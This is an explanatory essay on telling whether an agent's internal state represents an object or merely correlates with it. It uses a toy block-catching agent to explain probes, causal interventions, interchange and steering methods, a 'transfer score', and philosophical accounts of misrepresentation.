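# Setting an agent's internal state to the wrong object as a test of representation

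## Internal states, correlation and intervention

An agent, whether an animal, a robot or a computer program, has internal states that vary with the things around it. Some of these states may represent those things, meaning that they stand in for an object and guide what the agent does about it. Others may only vary with the object. One way to tell the two apart is to put the agent into the internal state it normally has for one object while a different object is present, and see which object its behaviour fits. This method depends on the distinction between observing a state and setting it. Researchers have used versions of the method on simulated agents, animals and trained neural networks.

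In a simple case, a block falls towards an agent, and one unit inside the agent is active whenever the block is small and inactive whenever it is large. This perfect match does not seem enough to show that the unit stands for the small block. A unit with no effect on the agent's behaviour could match the block's size just as well, and it would be odd to say that such a unit stands in for the block.

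An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Its sensors are the parts that respond directly to the world, and its behaviour is what it does, in this case how it moves. Its internal state is the values, at one moment, of some of the units or neurons between its sensors and its actions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It uses "internal state" as a neutral term for something that may or may not be a representation.

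### An agent with two units

Imagine an agent on the bottom row of a small screen. Blocks fall one at a time, half of them small and half large, and the agent must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Early in the fall its sensors respond differently to the two sizes. By the time it has to move, the sensor reading is the same for both, so the agent can only get the task right if something inside it has kept the size. (The task is a simplified cousin of one that Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, gave to simulated agents.)

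Unit M stores the block's size. An early reading from a small block sets it to 1, one from a large block sets it to 0, and it keeps that value until the block lands. The agent moves towards the block if M is 1 and away from it if M is 0. Unit C copies M before the agent moves, but C has no outgoing connections.

How closely each unit goes with the size of the block can be put as a number. Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

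I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values, p(x,y) is the probability that the two values occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are their probabilities taken singly. The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum.

Let X be the size of the block. Only two of the four possible pairs of size and M ever occur, small with 1 and large with 0, each with probability ½. Each size has probability ½ on its own, and so does each value of M, which makes the denominator ¼. So

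I(X;M) = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit.

One bit is the maximum information a variable can carry about which of two equally likely sizes is falling. Since C always has the same value as M, I(X;C) is also 1 bit.

A stricter measure of information does not separate them. Marstaller and colleagues count only the information that internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors carry at the same moment. This is meant to exclude states that merely pass on the current input, like those of a digital camera. When the invented agent decides, its sensors carry no information about size, so nothing is subtracted and the idle copy still carries one full bit by this measure.

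### Reading a state

In a large network nobody can write down the probabilities by hand, so researchers instead train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property of the world from an internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes the procedure. Researchers take a model f that already performs some task and record its internal state f_l(x) at layer l for each input x. They then train a second model g, often a linear one, to predict a property z from f_l(x), and report how well g does. In information-theoretic terms, training g amounts to estimating the mutual information between the state and the property. A probe on either M or C would predict the size of the block correctly every time.

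Probing has known pitfalls, and there are controls for some of them. A probe may memorise its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang randomise the labels and check how much accuracy survives. Other researchers run the same probe on a randomised version of the network, and find that a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. These controls help to establish that the information is in the state. In C it is, so C would pass them all. The limit that matters here is the one Belinkov raises, which is whether f uses the information that g discovers. Probing cannot settle this, because g has no access to what f then does with the state.

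### Setting a state

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer decide its value. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it for models in which each variable has an equation that gives its value from its causes. The operation do(x) deletes the equation for X, puts the constant X = x in its place, and leaves the rest of the model as it was. The equations for the invented agent are short:

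- M = 1 if the block is small, 0 if it is large
- C = M
- movement = towards the block if M = 1, away from it if M = 0

Under do(C = 1), the second line becomes C = 1. The third line does not contain C, so the movement still depends on M, and M still depends on the block. The agent therefore moves away from a large falling block, as it does without the intervention. Under do(M = 1), the first line becomes M = 1, and the agent moves towards the block whatever its size, so it places itself underneath a large falling block.

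The same contrast appears in the probabilities. P(towards | C = 1) is how often the agent moves towards the block in the trials where C happens to be 1, and P(towards | do(C = 1)) is how often it does so when an experimenter holds C at 1.

| Unit | Chance of moving towards the block when the unit happens to be 1 | Chance of moving towards the block when an experimenter sets the unit to 1 |
|---|---|---|
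| M | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | ½ |

The ½ is the share of small blocks, and so how often the agent moves towards the block when nobody interferes. The two notations look alike, but the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the do-operator, which stands for an action, is fundamentally different from conditioning, which stands for an observation.

Records of the agent's normal running cannot alone show whether C drives the movement. Consider a second agent in which M feeds C, and C, rather than M, drives the movement. On every trial, the two agents have the same values for size, M, C and movement, so any statistic computed from those records is the same for both, including the correlation between C and the movement. Yet do(C = 1) sends the second agent under a large block and makes no difference to the first. Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal question identifiable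 if any two models that satisfy one's assumptions and generate the same observations also give the same answer. These two models give different answers, so the effect of C is not identifiable from observation without a further assumption about the wiring.

The agent's mistakes do not help distinguish M from C either. Suppose that M is wrong in one trial in ten, whatever the size of the falling block (a case of misrepresentation, if M represents the block at all). Both units then carry about 0.53 bits about size, and the agent moves the wrong way in exactly the trials where both are wrong. An observer who noticed that C's errors match the agent's would seem to have excellent evidence for C.

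A researcher can rule a unit out by inspecting the connections if nothing leads out of it, as with C in the invented agent. In a trained network, inspection seldom settles whether a connected unit affects what the network does. The researcher has every connection on file, but a typical unit feeds many others, and a connection can exist without making any difference to the network's behavior.

So reading a state, however accurately, cannot show that the agent uses it. Whether C still counts as a representation depends partly on what the word means. Baker and colleagues separate four things that people may want from a representation: that it carries information, that the information is useful for the agent's goals, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. C meets all but the last. Much work in machine learning requires only the first, and by that standard a person's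 heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions, since each serves some research purpose, and there is little point in arguing about the label. But if the question is which states guide behaviour, C does not qualify, because the agent does not use it.

### Idle information in real networks

C is a toy example, and training might not leave unused information in a real network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) also begins with a toy example, a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. It computes three hidden values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output depends only on the second. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe reads i + j from the first hidden value without error, but this doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.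 When the first hidden value is set to 9, as if the first two inputs were 4 and 5, the output is still 6. It would be 12 if the network added the third number to that value.

They then turned to BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes found information about the relation between the sentences' object phrases (such as "no bread" and "every book") at nearly all the locations examined. When they replaced the state at a location with the one BERT produced for a different pair of sentences, they found that only a few locations held this information in a way that affected BERT's answer.

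*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides an even closer match to M and C by comparing two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probe accuracy was 1.000 at every layer in Chameleon-7B and at least 0.999 at every layer in BAGEL, so a researcher using only the probes would have treated the models alike. Intervening along a single direction in the internal state had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL the effect was −7.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and intervening on sixteen directions at once produced no selective effect either. Near-perfect probe accuracy is therefore compatible with both outcomes, though BAGEL may still use the information, since some other intervention might have worked.

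Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task in which the relevant variables have exact values. They trained very small networks to continue strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They could decode the current position's nesting depth from the internal states, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. They then ablated the direction that carried depth, removing it without putting another meaningful state in its place, and accuracy did not fall. Blocking the one link that carries information from the matching open bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

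Removing the information did no harm, but this does not show that it was unused. Further interventions in the same study showed that the directions for depth and for distance between brackets help compute which earlier position the network attends to. The networks also had only two layers, and the task depends on retrieving a single item, which may favour a single decisive link.

Probes do sometimes point to the right place. Belinkov reports two earlier experiments on language models that support opposite conclusions about probes. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a model's internal states, and the model improved on examples designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model uses. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech and found that high probe accuracy does not necessarily go with a large loss in performance.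 A good probe result is therefore a reason to try an intervention at that place, but a poor predictor of the intervention's effect.

### "Beliefs" and "world models"

People who study trained networks care about this because they want to predict what a system will do. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list properties that researchers have read off internal states, including the position on an Othello board, the latitude and longitude of places, and truthfulness. People often call such findings the network's "world model" or its "beliefs". "Beliefs" is harmless as shorthand. A network believes that a block is small when it is in the internal state it normally has for a small block, which doesn't imply that it has a human kind of belief. But both terms suggest that the state will affect the network's behaviour, and reading a property off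 the state with a probe doesn't show that it will.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) illustrates the gap between correlation and causation with a probe that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's internal states. The study broke the probe down into many simpler features and tested which of them affected the model's behaviour when removed. Removing features chosen for both their closeness to the probe's direction and how active they were flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for closeness alone.

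*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked language models whether one thing causes another, and compared each Yes or No answer with a probe on the model's internal state. The models could encode the direction of causation and still fail to express it in their answers. In those cases, predicting the answer from the probe would have given the wrong result, even though the probe had read the state correctly.

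## Representation: standing in for an object and being wrong about it

Unit M in the invented agent matches the size of the falling block and also drives the movement. Most philosophers mean more than this by a representation. When bright light makes a person's pupils shrink, the nerve signals between eye and iris vary with the light and cause the shrinking, but calling them a representation of the light explains nothing more. Calling a state a representation means claiming that it stands in for an object in guiding behaviour and can therefore guide the agent wrongly.

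### Standing in for what the senses do not supply

The philosopher John Haugeland argues that an agent must often adjust its behaviour to things it is not currently sensing, such as food behind a wall or a predator that has stopped moving. He calls whatever guides the behaviour in their place a representation. M fits this description because the agent's sensor reading is the same for both block sizes when it has to move, and M guides its movement in place of the sight of the block.

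A purely reactive agent needs no such stand-in. Suppose its sensors register the block's size the whole time the block is falling, and a relay unit passes the current reading straight to the motors. The relay's value matches the size perfectly, and an experimenter who sets it to 1 can send the agent under a large block, so neither a probe nor an intervention distinguishes the relay from M. Covering the block halfway through its fall does distinguish them. M keeps its value and its agent still moves correctly, while the relay has no reading to pass on, so the reactive agent does no better than chance.

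Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a similar distinction. Yetman reserves "representation" for cases in which an organism forms an internal proxy for some feature of its surroundings and works on that proxy to decide what to do. This excludes responding to a stimulus by reflex and adjusting to it through a continuous loop of perception and action. The feature can still be in view at the time. M has the same value while the agent can see the block's size, and it is a stand-in even then because it could keep that value without the view.

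A camera fails to qualify for a different reason. Its memory card keeps a picture after the scene has gone, but the stored picture doesn't guide any behaviour. Haugeland's distinction between recording and representing is also relevant, although he drew it while discussing whether one can translate descriptions into pictures. As *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, a post on the Brains blog, explains, a photograph of a written description records the description but does not thereby have its content, even though a reader may be able to recover that content from the photograph.

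The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call a task "representation-hungry" if it is hard to see how an agent could do it without internal stand-ins. Some of these tasks involve things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible. Others involve features with no common look, sound or smell, such as being for sale, so no fixed response to a stimulus will pick them out. Baker and colleagues mention brain cells in mice whose activity some researchers interpret as imagined maze routes that the mouse has never taken. If this interpretation is right, the route can't be coming from the mouse's surroundings at that moment.

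A representation-hungry task is a reason to look for a stand-in inside the agent, but it doesn't prove there is one. The block-catching agent could take one step to the left whenever the early reading comes from a small block, and later choose its move based on its position. Its position would then store the block's size, so none of its units would have to. Baker and colleagues allow for such cases by letting "internal" include the body, or even parts of the environment.

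### What counts as an error

A stand-in for a missing object may not match it. How much a researcher can say about such failures depends on which notion of representation they use. Baker and colleagues sort these notions into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used.

At the level of information, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about location, so neither person's states count as wrong at this level. This holds even though the wearer at first reaches left for things on the right, an error we would naturally attribute to misrepresenting where those things are.

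The result is the same for the invented agent. If we rewire it so that M is 0 for every small block and 1 for every large one, and change nothing else, the agent gets every trial wrong. Yet I(X;M) is still 1 bit, because mutual information depends on how reliably the values of X and M pair up, not on which value goes with which. Likewise, M carries the same amount of information whether it is wrong in nine trials out of ten or in one.

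Some notions of information leave even less room for error. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion, a state carries the information that a block is small only if the block is small. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing required carrying information in this sense.

At the level of usability, researchers add an assumption about the agent's goals. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do, that a face-sensitive region of the brain responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. Going by information alone, the region correctly represents "a face or something like one". This is an instance of what *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), following Jerry Fodor, describes as the disjunction problem. If one assumes that the region serves to identify other people, its response to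 an outlet is a mistake. An assumption about format can have the same effect. The activity patterns for faces and outlets may differ, but if a simple linear decoder cannot fully separate them, the cases it gets wrong count as errors. Both verdicts depend on the researcher's assumptions, so two researchers who disagree about what the region is for cannot resolve their disagreement at this level. The region might also have no effect on behaviour.

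At the level of use, a researcher can start from a particular failure and look for the state that caused it. Suppose a hand closes on empty air as though a solid object were there. A reasonable guess is that some internal state had the effect it would have had if the object had been within reach, and the researcher can check this by changing that state. Prism glasses also look different at this level. The wearer's visual system still has good information about where the object is, but the error arises in how that information guides the reach. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse" and suggest that it is a further kind of misrepresentation.

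### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into something that researchers can test on language models. She considers a system that performs some task, the internal states it goes through on the task's inputs, and a property of those inputs, such as whether a word is a noun. The states represent the property if they meet three criteria:

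- **Information:** the states carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Yetman gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. That information doesn't affect how anyone navigates with the map, so the map meets both Information and Use for the streets but only Information for the ink.

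A successful probe is enough to establish Information. To establish Use, Harding proposes ablating the property. The ablation must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while leaving the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a language model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating grammatical number moves both to 50%, the model was using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the change is no evidence about whether the model was using number.

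A state can be wrong about a property only if states of its kind generally carry information about that property. If a coin toss determined M's value, the agent would often end up under large blocks, but M would not be mistaken about their size, because it would not represent size at all.

To show how one could test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT's internal state is the one it would have if "waltzes" were a verb. The researcher then changes the state h into a new state a(h) such that

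D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

for every plausible probe g, again leaving other properties alone. Here g(h) stands for the probabilities that the probe reads off the state, and p for the true ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first. Since "waltzes" is certainly a noun in this sentence, D is just log₂ of 1 divided by the probability that the probe gives to "noun". A change that raised this probability from 0.1 to 0.8 would bring D down from 3.3 bits to 0.3. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. If it does not, the researcher has to look for the error elsewhere.

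Errors can start inside the agent or outside it. Noise may flip M, or M may work normally while a large block happens to give the early reading typical of a small one. Philosophers disagree about whether the second case is real misrepresentation, and their answers depend on their theories of what fixes a state's content.

### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Harding includes Misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. A model's use of information about a property helps explain why it succeeds, and it may fail because a state that normally occurs with one property has occurred in the presence of another.

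Yetman takes four conditions to be jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman does not require that the state could be in error, because accuracy does not determine whether behaviour succeeds. A traveller with an accurate map of Toronto whose compass rose points the wrong way will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will serve a driver who keeps to them as well as a perfect map would. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so the criteria for representation need not include misrepresentation.

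The two maps show that one cannot infer accuracy from success, or inaccuracy from failure, but Harding's criterion doesn't need that inference. It requires only that a state can be wrong, and she writes that wrong states typically, though not always, make performance worse. The traveller with the upside-down map is misusing an accurate representation, and to explain why she is lost one has to mention both the map and how she reads it. The highway map seems to help Yetman even less, since the example depends on the possibility that a map can show streets where there are none. Harding could add that the map is accurate relative to the task of driving on highways. Yetman anticipates this and objects that a map of the city should help to explain any journey across it, so tying representation to one task makes it explain less. That is a fair objection to relying on tasks, but the side streets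 on the map are still wrong.

In a footnote, Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state and that nobody can know something false, so some representations cannot misrepresent. On an ordinary view, however, someone who knows that a shop is open would have been in much the same state if the shop had closed early without notice, and would then have had a false belief. On this view, we call the state "knowledge" only when it is correct, even though it could have been wrong, just as a winning ticket could have lost. Philosophers who take knowledge to be a basic kind of mental state will reject this reply. But Yetman's conditions are meant for things like feature detectors and cognitive maps, and it is not clear that "knowledge" is the right word for those.

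Yetman's account may allow for the possibility of error even though it doesn't list it. Yetman recommends testing whether a system can exploit the information in a state by altering the state and checking whether behaviour changes in a way that fits the state's supposed content. Altering the state without changing the feature it supposedly represents creates a mismatch between the two.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, drop the misrepresentation criterion for another reason. They look for internal states that mark statements as true or false and so function as beliefs in a language model. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use. A model with such states can mark a statement wrongly, so they consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes. They add that part of checking for use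 is switching the truth values and observing the effect. In their example, a prompt describes a rainy day and asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model picks the umbrella. If pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it pick the newspaper, this is evidence that the model uses the state.

Whether the criterion is redundant therefore depends on how one tests for use. Imagine an agent that stores the block's size in two units and moves only when they agree. Blanking one unit makes the agent stay put and lowers its performance, which correctly shows that the agent uses the unit. But the ablation doesn't show what a wrong value would do. Setting one unit to the wrong size would also make the agent stay put, because the units would disagree, rather than send it under a large block. A researcher who switches values would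 discover this, and that test already relies on the possibility of error, so Harding's extra criterion adds something only when the researcher does nothing but ablate.

Nobody in this dispute denies that representations can be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein would see no point in calling a model's states beliefs if its mistakes about truth made no difference to its performance.

### Failed actions and learning from them

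The philosophers Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski argue that misrepresentation explains why actions fail and how agents learn from their mistakes.

When the invented agent moves under a large block, its movement can be explained by the fact that M was 1 and M drives the motors. But this doesn't explain why the movement is a poor response to the large block, or why it would have been a good response to a small one. Saying that M misrepresents the block as small explains both. It also explains why the agent makes the same mistake whether noise flipped M, dirt covered a sensor or the block fell at an odd angle. A purely physical account would need a separate explanation for each case.

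However, misrepresentation need not lead to failure. Baker and colleagues point out that some creatures may do better if their internal state for "a predator is nearby" errs on the side of false alarms, because fleeing from nothing is much less harmful than failing to flee from a predator. An animal that flees from a rustling leaf has mistaken the leaf for a predator, but the habit of fleeing from such sounds may keep it alive.

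An agent can itself use the difference between its state and the world to learn. Suppose the invented agent can feel how large a block is when it lands. If M was 1 and the block is large, the process that sets M needs repair. If M was 0 and the agent moved under the large block anyway, M was right and the connection from M to the motors is at fault. By comparing M with the later reading, the agent can tell these cases apart and change the right part.

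An agent can also learn by trial and error, adjusting its connections using only the fact that a trial went badly. Nothing inside the agent then compares a state with the world, so Bielecka and Miłkowski's point about learning is weaker for such agents, although misrepresentation may still explain the failed action.

### Why possible error allows an experiment

As long as M matches the block, the agent approaches small blocks and avoids large ones, whether its movements follow M or follow the block itself by some route that bypasses M. The movements reveal which one the agent follows only when M does not match the block. If a large block is falling and M is 1, the agent moves towards the block if it follows M and away if it follows the block itself.

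Natural errors are not enough, because an early misreading that makes M wrong may also cause errors in any other route from the sensors to the motors. The experimenter has to make only M wrong. Harding describes an intervention that moves a state towards any label the researcher chooses, and correcting BERT's state for "waltzes" is the special case in which the label is true. The wrong-object test uses a false label instead, putting the agent into the state it normally has for one object while another is present. Ablation cannot replace this intervention, because an agent with a blank state has no particular wrong object for its behaviour to fit.

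The experiment is possible even if the agent has never made a mistake. M may have matched the size of the block on every trial so far, but an experimenter can still change either one without changing the other.

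## The test: one object present, the internal state of another

We can tell which unit drives the invented agent by reading its equations. Now suppose a larger agent has learned the same task. It has fifty unlabelled units between its sensors and its motors, and it occasionally gets a block wrong. A probe can read the size of the block from ten of these units. The wrong-object test can show whether those ten units guide the agent's movement or only vary with the size of the block.

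### The procedure

Let x be the present object, which is in front of the agent. Let x′ be the represented object, for which the agent would normally have the state the experimenter imposes. Here x is a large block and x′ is a small one.

1. Let the agent deal with many small and many large blocks undisturbed. Record what it does, and record the values of the candidate units at a fixed moment in each fall.
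2. Write down what each account predicts. If the candidate units stand in for the size of the block, the agent will move under a large block when they have their "small" values. If they are a by-product, it will still avoid the block.
3. Drop a large block.
4. At the fixed moment, give the candidate units the values they have for a small block.
5. Leave the sensors alone, so that they go on responding to the large block.
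6. Score whether the agent's behaviour fits a small block, a large block or neither.

If the experimenter also fed the sensors the readings of a small block from the start, the agent would catch the large block whichever of its units mattered. For this agent, the right time to change the internal state is just after the sensors stop being able to tell the two sizes apart. Before then, the next reading may restore the "large" values. Once the agent has moved, the change may come too late to make a difference.

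Researchers must make the prediction before they see the result, and it can be exact. For the adding network of Geiger and colleagues, the hypothesis that it adds the first two numbers and then the third predicted an output of 12. The network output 6, which counted against the hypothesis. To prove such a hypothesis, the prediction must hold for every pair of inputs. If each input is three digits from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs, which a computer can check.

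Larger networks don't allow such a complete check, and they offer many more places to look. An experimenter who tries a hundred groups of units and reports the one with the largest effect may well have found it by luck. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the candidate and the measure of behaviour on one set of data, then testing them on independent data with a fixed protocol.

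### Ways to set the state

The most direct way is to copy a donor state, the values that the candidate units had while a real small block was falling. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The experimenter does not need to know how the ten units encode size, and each unit gets a value it has actually had. But the copy includes anything else those units encode. If they also encode the block's position, and the small block was further to the left, the agent ends up with the wrong position as well as the wrong size. The donor trial should therefore match the test trial in everything except size.

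Adding a direction is more selective. The values of the ten units form a vector h, and a linear probe for size supplies a direction v along which small and large blocks differ. As Yetman describes it, adding a vector moves the state from pointing towards one feature to pointing towards another. The new state is

h + αv

where α sets how far to go. Suppose that v has length 1, and that the states for large blocks average −2 along v and those for small blocks average +2. Then α = 4 takes a typical "large" state to where the "small" ones usually lie, and changes nothing at right angles to v. The weakness of this method is that the experimenter has to trust the probe. The direction that best predicts size may not be the one the agent uses, which is one possible explanation for the null result in BAGEL.

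Researchers can't set every neuron in an animal's brain to a chosen value, but they can look for cells that are active when x′ is present and stimulate them, with light or an electric current, while the animal faces x. This method is coarser because cells that respond to x may stay active and leave the brain in a mixture of the two states.

### Controls

A large change to ten units might make the agent blunder under a large block merely by disrupting the network. To find out how often this happens, the experimenter measures the distance between the original state and the imposed one, then moves the original state the same distance in a random direction. Pierucci and colleagues list such matched random directions among the controls that separate a specific effect from general disruption. This control may be too easy to pass, since a network with many units is probably insensitive to most directions.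 A harder version imposes a difference that the agent registers but that is unrelated to size, such as how long ago the last block landed.

Copying in a state might also disrupt the agent's behaviour. To check, the experimenter drops a large block and copies in a donor state from another large block. The agent should avoid the block as usual. If it doesn't, the procedure is at fault, and the agent's behaviour in the main test is hard to interpret.

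The reverse swap presents a small block and imposes the "large" state. An agent that follows the candidate units should now let the block fall past. This guards against a change that makes the agent approach everything. With such a change, the agent would move under large blocks in the main test, but it would still catch small blocks in the reverse swap.

All of these trials need a fair baseline. Pierucci and colleagues ask for the unmodified state under the same input and conditions. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, where the experimenter can replay the same fall and change only the internal state.

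### The transfer score

One number can summarise how much of the agent's behaviour went along with the imposed state. Let b(x) be the rate at which the undisturbed agent catches x, b(x′) the rate at which it catches x′, and b(x, s′) the rate at which it catches x when the experimenter imposes the state for x′. Call the following ratio the transfer score:

T = [b(x, s′) − b(x)] / [b(x′) − b(x)]

The denominator is the normal difference in the agent's behaviour toward the two objects. The numerator is how much of that difference setting the internal state produces by itself. T is 0 if the agent still treats the large block as large, and 1 if it catches large blocks as often as it normally catches small ones.

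Suppose that the agent normally catches 97 of 100 small blocks and 3 of 100 large ones. With the "small" state imposed, it catches 85 of 100 large ones. Then

T = (85 − 3) / (97 − 3) = 82/94 = 0.87

The table adds invented results for the controls. In the reverse swap, x is the small block and x′ is the large one, so the score is (20 − 97) / (3 − 97) = 77/94.

| Block present | Imposed on the candidate units | Catches in 100 trials | Transfer score |
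|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Nothing | 97 | – |
| Large | Nothing | 3 | – |
| Large | "Small" state | 85 | 0.87 |
| Large | Random change of equal size | 12 | 0.10 |
| Large | State from another large block | 4 | 0.01 |
| Small | "Large" state | 20 | 0.82 |

With a hundred trials in each condition, the score of 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way from chance alone. The margin grows quickly as the agent gets worse at the task. If the agent normally caught 52 small blocks and 48 large ones, one extra catch would move the score by 0.25, making the test nearly useless.

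Middling scores are hard to interpret. If the change simply confused the agent, so that it picked a direction at random and caught half the large blocks, its score would be (50 − 3)/94 = 0.5, which looks like partial success. An agent that followed the candidate units on half the trials and the block on the other half could get the same score. The experimenter should therefore also report how often the behaviour fitted neither object, for example because the agent hesitated or stood still, and compare the score with the one for a random change.

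With a score of 0.87, the missing 0.13 could come from other units that carry the block's size or from an imposed state that was not quite right, so the score doesn't mean that the ten units hold 87% of the agent's representation of size.

### The argument and how its premises can fail

Leaving aside chance for the moment, the reasoning behind the test goes like this:

1. The agent normally has the imposed state when a small block is falling, and not when a large one is.
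2. The experimenter changed that state and nothing else, apart from what followed from the change.
3. If the state stands in for the size of the block, the agent will treat the large block as small. If the state is a by-product, the agent will treat the large block as large.
4. The agent treated the large block as small.

If the premises are true, the state is not a by-product, though any of them could be false. The test also supports the view that the state stands in for the size of the block, but only to the extent that there are no better rivals. It does not prove this view, because another account might predict the same behaviour.

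The imposed state may not be the one that normally goes with x′, especially when the experimenter relies on a probe. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a language model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably picked up something that correlated with truth in the training examples. A researcher who used such a probe to make the model "believe" a false statement would be imposing a state that normally goes with something else.

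The change may also affect more than the intended state. Harding points out that the same units can carry information about several properties, so she proposes checking that probes for the other properties give about the same results before and after the change. If a probe for position gives a different result after the experimenter imposes the "small" state, the agent's movement could be due to the changed position information rather than the size information. Sometimes no intervention passes this check. Yetman concludes that the two kinds of information are inseparable in such a system, but the experimenter still can't test the effect of size alone.

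The predictions can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the agent stores three copies of the block's size and acts on the majority value. Changing one copy has no effect, so the agent still avoids the large block and the transfer score is 0, even though all three copies help guide it. Yetman compares such cases to a house burned down by a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. This is a concern for trained networks because common training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout, for example, does so by switching off random units during training. Yetman proposes rerunning the system on the same input and intervening on a different state each time. Under the majority rule, however, changing any single copy would give a null result, so the experimenter would have to change at least two copies together.

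Changing a by-product can also disrupt the agent's behaviour. A unit may have weak connections to the motors that make no difference at its usual values, but disturb the movement when the unit is suddenly set to a value that clashes with the rest of the network. The random change gives only a rough estimate of how often this happens.

Finally, the behaviour may not have fitted x′. An agent that freezes will still catch any block that lands on it, and a careless experimenter will score this as an ordinary catch. It is safer to score the direction and timing of the movement, and to set the scoring rule before looking at the results.

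### How strong the evidence is

Real agents are noisy, so neither account predicts the same behaviour on every trial. Suppose that the representational account predicts that the agent will move under the large block on 90% of trials with the "small" state imposed, and that the by-product account predicts 10%. In ten independent trials, the agent does so eight times. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this result is on the two accounts:

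(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁸ / 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441

Each success multiplies the ratio by 9 and each failure divides it by 9. With six more successes than failures, the result favours the representational account by 9⁶, or about 531,000, to 1. Someone who began by thinking the by-product account a thousand times more probable should now think the representational one about 531 times more probable.

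These ratios depend on the predictions used to calculate them. Suppose the by-product account adds that the change confuses the agent, so that it moves under the block half the time. The ratio is then (0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5¹⁰, or about 4.4 to 1, and the same eight successes are weak evidence instead of overwhelming evidence. This is the main reason to run the random control. If random changes of equal size lead to a catch on 12% of trials, it is hard to argue that disturbance alone would lead to one on 50%. With a predicted catch rate of 12% instead of 10% under the by-product account, the ratio is still about 129,000 to 1.

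The figure of 0.9 is open to question as well, since few theories of representation predict a specific success rate. Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor, which averages over the rates an account allows instead of picking one. If the representational account treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of exactly eight successes in ten is 1/11. If the by-product account still predicts 0.1, the Bayes factor is about 249,000 to 1 in favor of the representational account, so committing to 0.9 made little difference. They add that the two models, their priors and the comparison should be fixed before anyone evaluates the evidence, and that the causal interpretation rests on the design of the intervention, not on the statistics.

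The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If all ten trials use the same donor state, anything peculiar about that state will be present in all ten. Drawing each donor state from a different fall makes the assumption more reasonable.

More trials can't distinguish between two accounts that make the same prediction. Suppose the candidate units hold a command to move towards the block, and no information about its size. The agent should then move under the large block on 90% of trials, just as the representational account predicts, so the likelihood ratio between the two accounts is exactly 1 however many trials are run.

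### Ablation and the value of a specific mistake

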